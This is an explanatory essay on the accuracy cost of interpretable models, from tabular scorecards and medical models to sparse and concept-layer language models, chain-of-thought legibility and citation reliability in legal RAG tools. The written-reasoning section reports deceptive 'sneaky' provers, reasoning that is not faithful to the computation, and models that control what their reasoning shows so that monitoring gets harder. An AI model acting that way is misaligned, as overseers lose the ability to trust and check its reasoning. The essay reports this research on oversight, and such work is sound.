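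*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3, a neural network, beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. Predicting default is the kind of noisy problem where Hoadley's scorecard had done well. Rudin wrote in 2025 that neural networks hadn't made progress on many noisy problems "because they can't", which no longer looks right as a general statement about tables. Both TabPFN-3 and CatBoost are opaque, though, and the count doesn't show how large the wins were.

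The argument still holds for some tables. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an EBM with nine other models that predicted heart disease from survey answers. In the main comparison the EBM scored 0.8430, CatBoost 0.8439 and the foundation model TabICL 0.8440. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences below 0.005 as unimportant. By that standard, every model matched the EBM except one foundation model, which did worse. Survey answers probably contain limited information about a person's heart, and all the models seem to have extracted most of it.

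The EBM, the readable model, scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL needed more than 19 minutes on a graphics processor. An organisation that trains a model once and uses it every day could quickly make up for the EBM's longer training time.

An engineer can therefore expect a readable model to be slightly less accurate than boosted trees on a typical table, and often further behind the newest networks, though on some tables it will lose no accuracy. Training an EBM alongside an opaque model takes little extra effort, so there is little reason to guess the difference instead of measuring it.

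### Where readable rules lose accuracy: donated kidneys

An average can hide where accuracy is lost. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) traced the loss case by case in a study of kidney donation.

In the United States, officials offer a donated kidney to patients in a fixed order. Any patient can turn it down, and the kidney deteriorates while the offers continue. Nearly 30% of the kidneys that surgeons recovered in 2023 were never transplanted. Officials can skip the order for a kidney that looks hard to place, but this is unfair to the patients at the top of the list, so officials should do it only when necessary.

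Pollack and colleagues trained models to predict whether someone would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. Two of the models, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest, were readable. The researchers assigned a penalty of 1 to leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order and 0.5 to skipping the order needlessly. If p is the probability of early acceptance, the average penalty is 1 − p for keeping the order and 0.5p for skipping it, so skipping is better when p is below 2/3.

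Each readable model gave a 99% confidence interval for p and made a decision only if the whole interval was on one side of 2/3. If only one model made a decision, the system used it. If neither did, or their decisions conflicted, the system passed the decision about the kidney to a human or, in this study, to an opaque XGBoost model.

Readable rules decided 93.5% of 21,574 test cases. The whole system's average penalty per decision was 0.143, 9.1% higher than the 0.131 for XGBoost alone. In the 79.4% of cases where both readable models reached the same decision, they did almost as well as XGBoost (0.114 against 0.108). About two-thirds of the increase came from the 14.2% of cases that only one readable model decided. When that model was the tree, the average penalty was 0.287, against XGBoost's 0.224. If the designers had also sent all the cases decided by only one model to XGBoost, readable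 rules would still have decided almost four-fifths of the kidney cases, and the system's average penalty would have been only 3% or 4% higher than XGBoost's.

Even a small loss in accuracy matters here. Among 2,738 discarded kidneys of reasonable quality, the readable system flagged 1,920 for faster placement and XGBoost flagged 2,079, a difference of 159. Flagging a kidney does not guarantee that anyone would have accepted it.

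However, these figures measure how well each model predicts doctors' past decisions, which may have been wrong. The readable system's decisions reduce to 113 rules, few enough for a person to check against medical research. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent check them against 20 publications. It recommended keeping 62 rules, sending 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of those eight sent kidneys with acute injuries outside the normal order, although recent studies suggest that such kidneys can work well. Doctors still need to review the audit, but if it is right, some of XGBoost's extra accuracy may come from predicting refusals that doctors should stop making.

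### The pneumonia model

The best-known example of a readable model exposing a dangerous pattern began with a large American project in the mid-1990s. The project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home.

Neural networks were the most accurate models. The project measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who died than for a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one dataset, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77.

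The project also tried a program that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. This pattern was in the data because hospitals knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

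The neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining the network without the asthma column, but they couldn't tell what else the network had learned that might need fixing, so they chose logistic regression instead. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one weight. On the dataset with the widest gap between the two models, this choice would have lowered AUC by 0.09, a very large loss to accept for readability.

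Two decades later, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues applied an early version of the EBM to the project's other pneumonia dataset. The dataset covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. The researchers also used a newer dataset of almost 300,000 patients to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home.

| Model | Kind | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
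|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Readable | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | Readable | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Readable | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | Opaque | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | Opaque | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The old neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, so the new additive model roughly matched it. At least on these two problems, the readable model was about as accurate as the black-box models.

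Like the older models, the additive model learned that asthma lowers risk, but a separate graph for asthma made the pattern visible. Caruana and colleagues describe two ways to correct it. An engineer can delete the asthma term, or a doctor can redraw its graph so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero across the patients, so deleting one doesn't raise or lower the model's predictions overall.

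### The work that each discovery creates

Repairing a graph takes a few seconds, but working out that it needs repair can take much longer. Several of the model's 56 terms besides asthma looked suspicious. For example, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but said this should be investigated before anyone changed the model. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s researchers had missed the chest-pain pattern because their rule-learning program never produced a rule about it.

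Other graphs raised questions about the records. The model's risk curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and the data contained no heart rates in that range. Whoever prepared the data had apparently treated rates in that range as normal and entered zero. Risk also jumped at ages 67 and 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. The second might occur because doctors treat very old patients differently, or it might be an accident of the data.

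An engineer has to notice each oddity, a doctor has to say whether it makes medical sense, and someone may have to find out how the hospital collected the data. Then they have to agree on a repair, which they often can't work out from the data. No record shows how asthma patients would have fared without treatment, so a doctor who redraws the asthma graph has to estimate the risk from medical knowledge. The repaired model is safer to use, but it will probably score slightly worse on the old data, where the asthma pattern was real.

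Whether a pattern needs repair depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022) points out that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen to patients under the care they normally get. A hospital has to repair the model before using it to choose treatment.

This kind of checking becomes impractical as the table grows. The model for returns to hospital had more than 4,000 terms and took two to three days to train on ten computers. Caruana and colleagues looked at the most important terms for three patients rather than reading the whole model. This is a good way to understand those patients' predictions, but it could easily miss a dangerous pattern that affects others.

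Builders of readable models may also need to do more work on the columns before training. FICO (2018), formerly Fair, Isaac, mentions the "considerable manual effort" needed to develop complex characteristics and to divide customers into groups. For *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers how well they understood each column of two datasets, so that a model could favour the clearer columns. Each volunteer answered eight or nine questions about each of 10 or 12 columns, or around 100 questions in total.

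In other respects, newer readable models save experts' time. For the 1990s logistic regression, doctors had divided every measurement into ranges by hand, such as ages 18–39, 40–54 and 55–63. The additive model learned its curves from the raw numbers, and its AUC fell by about 0.01 when Caruana and colleagues made it use the doctors' ranges.

Having experts check a readable model can also make its predictions more accurate. From 2007, Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using repair tickets and records of underground cables that went back to the 1880s. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression, but the power company's engineers could understand the logistic regression models. Their comments helped Rudin's team find faults in the data and define the problem better, which improved the predictions. An opaque model trained on the same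 records would have had the same faults in its data, and the engineers would have had much less to comment on.

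## Language models built to be readable

An additive model can show a curve for a patient's age because age means something by itself. A language model's input is a string of *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and most tokens mean little out of context. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, combines these lists using millions or billions of learned *weights*, and outputs a score for each token that could come next.

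Nobody has made a language model that people can read from end to end, but two companies have trained models whose workings people can partly read. Researchers at OpenAI found that their readable models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, found instead that readability added little overhead, and that the overhead did not grow with the size of the model.

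### OpenAI's weight-sparse models

A neuron in an ordinary network typically has thousands of connections and takes part in many unrelated tasks, so people struggle to say what it does. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and removed almost all the connections. After each training step, a program kept the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. The number of weights it kept fell gradually, usually reaching its final level halfway through training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share one idea with many other neurons, so the network tends to keep each idea in one place.

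Even a sparse model is too big to read whole. Gao and colleagues therefore wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and looked for the smallest part of the model that could do each task. They call this part the task's *circuit*. Their program puts an on-off switch on every node (a neuron or another single channel for numbers) and adjusts the switches to minimise

error on the task + λ × number of nodes left on.

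A node that is off stays at its average value, so it carries no information about the current text. The program searches for the smallest circuit that reaches a set accuracy, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary, or *dense*, model that predicted code equally well. When Gao and colleagues switched off the circuit and left the rest of the model running, the model did badly at the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

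One circuit closes a quotation mark in Python, where a string that opens with a single mark must end with a single mark and likewise for double marks. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works as follows:

1. An early layer computes two signals for each token. One is positive for any opening quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an *attention head*, a component that copies information from earlier tokens, uses the "any mark" signal to find the opening mark and copies the "double or single" signal from it.
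3. A positive value raises the score of a closing double mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

A programmer might well write the same procedure by hand.

### A failure that the circuit predicted

Another circuit determines how many square brackets should close a list. A list inside another list needs two. The circuit produces a signal at each opening bracket, averages the signal over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

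Reading the circuit reveals a flaw in this method. Suppose the signal is 1 at each of two opening brackets and 0 elsewhere. After 20 tokens the average is 0.1, but after 200 tokens it is only 0.01, which may be too low. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that the model would leave out a bracket at the end of a long nested list. They also correctly predicted that stray opening brackets in an earlier comment would raise the average and make the model close a simple list with two brackets.

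The failure on long lists also occurred in dense models of similar ability. Engineers could have found it by testing long lists, but only if they had thought to try them. The circuit showed the researchers which inputs to try, and this is much more useful than a plausible explanation of an answer the model has already given.

### The price of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple and spent roughly a researcher-day on each, but they only partly understood the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit had 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough that someone might have found the circuit without knowing the task. The bracket circuit's main components had 283, and the researchers left 59 less important components out of their description of that circuit.

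Automation could reduce this labour. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* describes a system in which a language model writes a short account of when a given weight matters and then checks it on new text. The paper reports that 17–35% of the nonzero weights were interpretable in two sparse models, against 5–9% in two dense ones. Sparsity helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no adequate description. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) also counts the zeros as "trivially interpretable". This is fair, since a missing connection does nothing, but it makes a model that is 99.9% zeros look very readable.

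The larger drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Modern AI chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks but only about 60 trillion on other work. The nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered irregularly, so a chip either processes blocks that are mostly zeros or uses its slower circuits. Training also requires calculating an update for every weight, including the zeros, to determine which ones to keep.

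Gao and colleagues think better software could recover some of this loss, but they don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. They had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable. They hope to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, a 2020 model, and use them to learn what to look for in stronger models.

### Steerling-8B and its concept layer

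Guide Labs started from Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck. Its model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion weights and writes general text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues explain how it works in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

Most of Steerling-8B is a dense network that people can't follow. For each position in the text, this network produces a list of numbers, h. An ordinary model would turn h straight into scores for the possible tokens. In Steerling-8B, a *concept layer* first divides h into three parts:

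h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder.

The known concepts have names, such as "Mediterranean cuisine". Each has its own fixed list of numbers, which the layer multiplies by an activation between 0 and 1 that reflects how strongly the concept is present. The unknown concepts, of which there are about 100,000, work the same way, but the model finds them during training and nobody names them in advance. The remainder is whatever the concepts miss. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at any one position.

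The last step of the model only multiplies and adds, so the score of any token y splits exactly into

score(y) = known · w(y) + unknown · w(y) + remainder · w(y),

where w(y) is the list of weights for that token and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose the text so far is "The lawyer went to" and the token is "court". The concept "legal proceedings" might add 2.0 to its score, "public buildings" 0.5, an unnamed concept 1.2 and the remainder 0.3, for a total of 4.0. If an engineer removes "legal proceedings" and leaves everything else alone, the score falls to exactly 2.0.

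Steerling-8B has two other kinds of explanation. It learns by filling in blanks, so a blank is a familiar input to it. Engineers can therefore estimate how much a word in the prompt mattered by gradually replacing it with a blank and tracking how the score changes. A separate search finds training passages that resemble the output, though Madsen and colleagues caution that these passages did not necessarily cause it.

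### Four training losses

Training minimises a weighted sum of four errors, or *losses*:

L = L(language) + λ₁ L(concept) + λ₂ L(reconstruction) + λ₃ L(independence).

- The *language loss* measures how badly the model predicts the missing tokens, as in other models that learn by filling in blanks.
- The *concept loss* compares the known concepts with labels on the training text. Each label applies to a passage of roughly 150 to 256 tokens and doesn't show which tokens express the concept. The model therefore has to detect the concept only once per passage. If its activations at three blanks are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the probability for the passage is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5), or 0.64.
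- The *reconstruction loss* trains the unknown concepts to account for everything in h that the correct known concepts don't, so that the remainder shrinks.
- The *independence loss* penalises the unknown concepts for varying together with the known ones, which would mean that they repeated the same information.

The model's guesses about concepts were poor early in training, so the engineers often replaced them with the correct labels. Using the correct labels also helps keep hidden information from leaking into the concept scores. The engineers did this less often as the model improved, and by the end of the second stage of training it relied entirely on its own predictions.

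### A library of 33,000 concepts

People could never label the concepts in all of a language model's training text, so Guide Labs used other AI models.

Guide Labs' system, Atlas, split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages. A language model gave each passage about 10 to 15 short tags, such as "missing dog", producing roughly 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct. Atlas sorted these into 80,000 groups with similar meanings and discarded about 17,000 that weren't coherent. A language model named the remaining groups, and merging near-duplicates left a library of over 33,000 concepts. Guide Labs then trained a small model to recognise these concepts and ran it on 11 billion passages, totalling about 1.5 trillion tokens.

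The small model has about 0.6 billion weights. Labeling all the text with it took about 2% of the computing used to train Steerling-8B, by the usual estimate of two operations per weight for each token.

The labels are also rough. A language model rated the relevance of the assigned concepts from 1 to 5. The small model's labels averaged 2.94, compared with 3.50 for concepts taken directly from the original tags. Guide Labs counted any score of 2 or more as a success, so a success means only that the concept was at least minimally present.

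Guide Labs also checked whether the concepts make sense to people. Nine volunteers saw lists of words typical of 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. They said the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and were incoherent in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, people then rated possible names without knowing who had written them. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other volunteers. This is decent evidence that the naming works, but some of the named concepts are not very meaningful.

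### What the concept layer costs

A fair test of the cost needs two models that differ only in the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues trained many small models, with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing. They did this both for models that write from left to right, as most do, and for models that fill in blanks. They then fitted curves of the form

loss = a × C^(−b),

where C is the amount of computing and b measures how fast the loss falls as computing grows. Adding the concept layer changed b from 0.060 to 0.070 for left-to-right models and from 0.053 to 0.072 for the others.

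These figures make the improvement in readable models look steeper than it is. The concept library is the same size in every model, so it takes up about 89% of the smallest model and only 4% of Steerling-8B, which makes the smallest models unusually weak. Taken literally, the figures would mean that readable models improve faster than ordinary ones and would eventually overtake them, but Madsen and colleagues don't claim this. They conclude that the layer imposes a small penalty that stays the same as models grow.

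The evidence supports the claim that the increase in loss from making a model readable doesn't grow, at least over the range tested. Whether the increase is small is harder to judge, because making up a small difference in loss can take a lot of computing. On the curve for ordinary blank-filling models, making up a 1% higher loss would take about 20% more computing. The increase also couldn't be measured at full size, because Steerling-8B had no matching ordinary model. The best formula from the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, but its actual loss was 2.72.

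They compared the full-size model with six open models of similar size instead. Those models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing, and Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of their average. These are the average scores on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
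| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 |

The mean of the other six is 57.8, so Steerling-8B was about 11% behind. A version trained further to follow instructions was 26% behind, averaging 33.6 on a partly different set of tests while five comparable models averaged 45.4.

Neither gap measures how much performance is lost by making a model readable, because Steerling-8B also used less computing than its rivals. Madsen and colleagues attribute some of its weaknesses to a shortage of mathematics and code in its training text. LLaDA is the most similar rival, because it also fills in blanks. It scored about 10 points higher before instruction training and 21 points higher afterwards, but it too used more computing. All the rivals date from 2023 to early 2025, so even matching them would not make a model competitive today.

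The project also took engineering work that an ordinary model would not have needed. There were established settings for the usual parts of training but not for the concept layer, so the team tested its choices on smaller models first. Some choices that worked there failed at full size. Too many blanks late in training lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about a quarter from its peak. At about the same time, the known and unknown concepts became entangled. The team needed a second round of training, on 150 billion tokens, to repair most of the damage. Some of this extra work came from being first, since later teams could avoid these mistakes.

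### Do the named concepts drive the output?

A forum post about the release of *Steerling-8B* objected that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts did not affect its decisions.

The objection does not hold at the last step, where each token's score is a sum that includes the known concepts. Engineers can therefore calculate in advance how much changing one of those concepts will change the score. But the named concepts could still be a poor explanation of the output in several ways.

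Leakage can make a concept's name incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. They asked a language model to rate how well the tokens each concept promotes match its name, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

Much of the calculation may also depend on concepts that have no name. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the output in the base model, but this figure includes both named and unnamed concepts. In the "court" example, the named concepts contributed 2.5, the unnamed one 1.2 and the remainder 0.3, so concepts account for 92.5%. If the named concepts had contributed 0.5 and the unnamed one 3.2, the figure would still be 92.5%. A reader would want to know the share of the named concepts alone.

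The remainder also matters, though Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing it from the finished model had little effect on several tests. In an experiment with smaller models, the version trained without a remainder scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, where guessing gives 25%. The version trained with one scored 36%. Madsen and colleagues considered the loss too great and kept the remainder.

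Engineers can test the concepts by *steering*, which means adding a concept to the model's internal numbers and checking whether the text changes to match. At first, many rarer concepts never became active however strongly the engineers added them, and the writing got worse. Extra training on steering raised the score from 1.02 to 1.15 on a combined measure of topic and writing quality that runs from 0 to 2. But describing the concept in the prompt had already scored 1.16 before that training. Steering shows that the named concepts can influence the text, but so far it isn't clearly a better way to control the text than prompting.

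The main limitation is that the concept layer comes at the end. It can show that "legal proceedings" raised the score of "court", but the dense network below it determines how strongly that concept is present, and nobody can read how it does so. Madsen and colleagues say that they do not claim to make the entire model understandable.

### Why the two prices differ

OpenAI and Guide Labs were pricing different things.

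| | Weight-sparse models | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| What people can read | The whole procedure for a few simple tasks | How much each concept adds to a token's score |
| What they can't read | Most other behaviour | The network that computes the concepts, and the remainder |
| Size | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | About 8 billion weights |
| Training text | Python code | Web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code |
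| Reported price | 100 to 1,000 times the computing for similar ability | A small, fixed loss of efficiency |

Sparsity restricts every calculation in the model and makes it poorly suited to the chips that run it. The concept layer keeps the dense network and adds a relatively small component at the end. Because the remainder is whatever the concepts miss, the three parts always add up to the original h, so dividing h this way doesn't limit the model. The drawbacks come from the extra calculations and from the training that pushes information into the concepts.

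Within each project, the models performed worse as the researchers demanded more readability. Gao and colleagues found that, for a given model size, sparser weights gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Madsen and colleagues found that their smaller models got worse when every part of h had to pass through a concept. The two results are therefore compatible. Partly explaining a language model's output seems to require a fairly small sacrifice, while completely explaining its calculations requires a very large one with current methods.

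Which one is more useful depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether medical topics influenced a paragraph could get a useful answer from Steerling-8B. But an engineer could not have learned from its concept scores that a model counts brackets by averaging, or used them to predict the model's failure on long lists. That requires knowing the model's procedure, and nobody yet has a practical way to extract it from a general-purpose model.

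### Written reasoning

Most leading language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. The steps are in ordinary language and the model needs no special design, but a black box produces both the steps and the answer. Madsen and colleagues point out that ordinary training does not tie the steps to the calculation that produces the answer, so the reasoning can be plausible without being faithful to that calculation.

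Training can also make the steps hard to follow. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely. The reward is the same whether or not a person can understand the steps. If successful attempts skip steps, use odd abbreviations or switch between languages, the model learns to do the same.

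Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), then at OpenAI, studied how well people with limited time could judge language models' solutions to school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. People made nearly twice as many mistakes judging solutions from a model trained heavily for correct answers as they did with solutions from a less heavily trained one.

One remedy for hard-to-read solutions is a game between a strong model, the prover, and a weaker one, the verifier. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover earns a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, and the game repeats. The sneaky solutions teach the verifier to catch subtle errors, so the helpful prover has to write solutions that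 a weak but careful reader can check.

As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful solutions, even though only the small model had taken part in the game. They became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky ones. The helpful prover wrote more clearly but solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct. The models are old now, but rewarding only correct answers still does not encourage clear writing.

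The Chinese company DeepSeek met the same problem in a larger model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it describes an early version whose training rewarded correct answers and a required format. The model became good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. For the next version, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language:

reward = accuracy + (words in the intended language ÷ all words in the reasoning).

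If the reasoning should be in English and 150 of its 200 words are, the second part of the reward is 0.75. DeepSeek found that this part slightly reduced the model's performance, but kept it because people preferred the more readable text.

That drawback is small, but the language reward only encourages the model to write in one language. A model could earn the full reward for fluent English that skips the important step or has little to do with how it reached the answer. Stronger rewards for convincing reasoning carry a risk like the one in the forum post about Steerling-8B, because they may make the explanation look better without making it more faithful.

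Written reasoning is also becoming less complete. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They are also better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute adds that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning for overseeing these models.

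*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues (November 2026), found that a model's ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. Developers want those improvements for other reasons, so they may lose some readability without deciding to. Keeping all of a model's important reasoning in the text could then mean accepting a less capable model, and the gap in ability would widen as pretraining improved.

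## Tying answers to sources

People who can't follow how a language model reached an answer can still check the answer against a document. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches relevant passages, and the model writes an answer from them and cites them. The model remains a black box, and engineers have to build the rest of the system around it. Almost any part of that system can fail in a way that produces a wrong answer with a credible-looking citation.

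### From documents to a cited answer

Suppose a company wants a chatbot that answers staff questions about leave. A plain chatbot needs little more than a language model and a chat window. Building a full RAG system also takes the following steps.

1. *Collect and update the documents.* Someone has to find the current policies and replace each one when it changes. If last year's policy stays in the collection, the chatbot can quote it perfectly and still be wrong.
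2. *Split them.* A program cuts long documents into passages short enough to search and to hand to the model. A cut in the wrong place can separate "staff receive 20 weeks of leave" from "contractors do not qualify".
3. *Index the passages.* The program stores each passage so that it can find it quickly, either by its words or by a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The engineer should also store the date, country and legal status, because the wording often doesn't reveal them.
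4. *Search.* The system turns the question into one or more queries. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked a legal research tool whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The tool fetched material on dismissing bankruptcy and patent cases, but the real issue was negligence. Someone has to work that out before searching.
5. *Rank the results.* The model can't read everything, so a program picks the best passages. Similar wording is a poor guide. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, point out that the claim "treatment X reduces symptom Y" will match any paper that mentions both, including one that refutes it.
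6. *Write the answer.* The model can misread a good passage. In one answer, Westlaw's research tool cited a Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the Court had decided.
7. *Attach citations.* The model can add them as it writes, or a second program can add them afterwards. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool added them afterwards and left out any case that a later court had overruled, even when the answer relied on it. Readers then saw no source for the claims most likely to be false.
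8. *Verify.* A person or another model checks that each passage supports its sentence. This checker makes mistakes too.
9. *Abstain.* The system needs a rule for when to decline. A strict rule makes it refuse questions it could have answered, and a loose one lets unsupported answers through.

Many products stop after the seventh step, which gives best-effort grounding. Hard grounding needs the last two as well.

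### Citation precision and recall

Engineers measure citations in two ways:

precision = citations that support their sentence ÷ all citations

recall = sentences that their citations fully support ÷ all sentences that need support.

If a report has ten sentences that need support and 12 citations, nine of which support their sentences, its citation precision is 9/12, or 75%. Seven of the ten sentences are fully supported, one has only an irrelevant citation and two have none, so recall is 7/10, or 70%. Deleting the three bad citations would raise precision to 100% without changing recall. A vendor who quotes only precision may therefore be hiding many uncited claims.

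The longer a report is, the less likely it is that all its claims are supported. If each claim has support with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n claims have support is pⁿ. With p = 0.95, that is 60% for ten claims and 13% for 40. For a 40-claim report to be fully supported nine times in ten, p would have to be 0.997. Real errors tend to cluster, since one bad document can leave several claims unsupported, so more reports will be fully supported than the formula implies. But at p = 0.95, a 40-claim report still has two unsupported claims on average, and the reader doesn't know which claims they are.

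*Deep research agents* search the web over many steps and write long reports, so their claims can lose support at more points. Typically one model summarises pages, another writes notes from the summaries and a third assembles the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare this to a game of telephone. They tested three open-source agents and found citation recall of 59%, 29% and 7%. In the best, AI-Q, only 4% of the passages copied from a single page had lost important context, but 71% of the sentences in the notes contained a mistake, such as an invented detail or a missing citation.

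These results suggested giving AI-Q's final model the copied passages instead of the notes. When Hirsch and colleagues did this on a larger set of questions, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, and the reports were otherwise about as good. Telling the model not to use uncited information raised recall by nearly the same amount. The recall figures have standard errors of three or four points, so the true gain could be smaller or larger. Either change takes little work, but about three sentences in ten still lacked full support.

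### The legal-research study

Lawyers have a strong reason to want reliable citations, because courts punish them for bad ones. The legal research vendor LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

Magesh and colleagues tested these promises with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly in March 2024, before running them, so they couldn't later select the ones that embarrassed the vendors. There were four types:

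- 80 general research questions, some of them from bar exam practice
- 70 about law that varies between courts or has changed
- 22 with a false premise, such as a request for a case in which a pedestrian committed theft by absorbing sunlight meant for someone's solar panels
- 30 about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

An answer counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect or *misgrounded*, meaning that it cited a source that did not support it. The statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage counts as accurate if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which decided the point, misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, and incomplete if it cites nothing. A refusal to answer is also incomplete. People scored every answer by hand. Another scorer independently scored 48 answers and agreed with the original scores 85% of the time.

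Three legal research tools that search documents hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which had no documents to search and hallucinated on 43% of questions. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of questions, answered 65% accurately and gave incomplete answers to 18%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33%, answered 42% accurately and gave incomplete answers to 25%. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about 17%, but it answered only 19% accurately and gave incomplete answers to 62%. It searches only practice articles by the company's own lawyers, so it often had no relevant material to draw on.

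Much of the two Thomson Reuters tools' advantage over GPT-4 came from answering fewer questions. The answers they did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

Many of the errors were hard to spot. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it linked to a real case by a different judge. In another answer, it presented a rule as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. A lawyer who checked only that the link worked would have missed both mistakes.

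The causes of hallucinations differed between products. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often after it had found relevant documents. A better language model would probably have helped Westlaw most, while Lexis+ AI needed better search.

The vendors objected to the study. LawSites, a legal technology news site, reported that the first version covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's main research tool, and that Thomson Reuters said this was the wrong product for the questions. The researchers had asked for access to the Westlaw tool three times without success. When the company gave them access, they added the tool to the study and found that it hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

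LexisNexis said the study defined hallucination too broadly and that its own analysis had found a much lower rate. The broad definition seems right, since a real case that doesn't support the argument is no use in court. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes also checking whether the cited authority applies in the relevant place, at the relevant date and before the relevant court.

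LexisNexis also pointed out that it had released a new version in late April 2024, just after the tests. That objection is stronger, and it now applies to every product in the study. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and say their rates don't estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use.

### Newer evidence on legal tools

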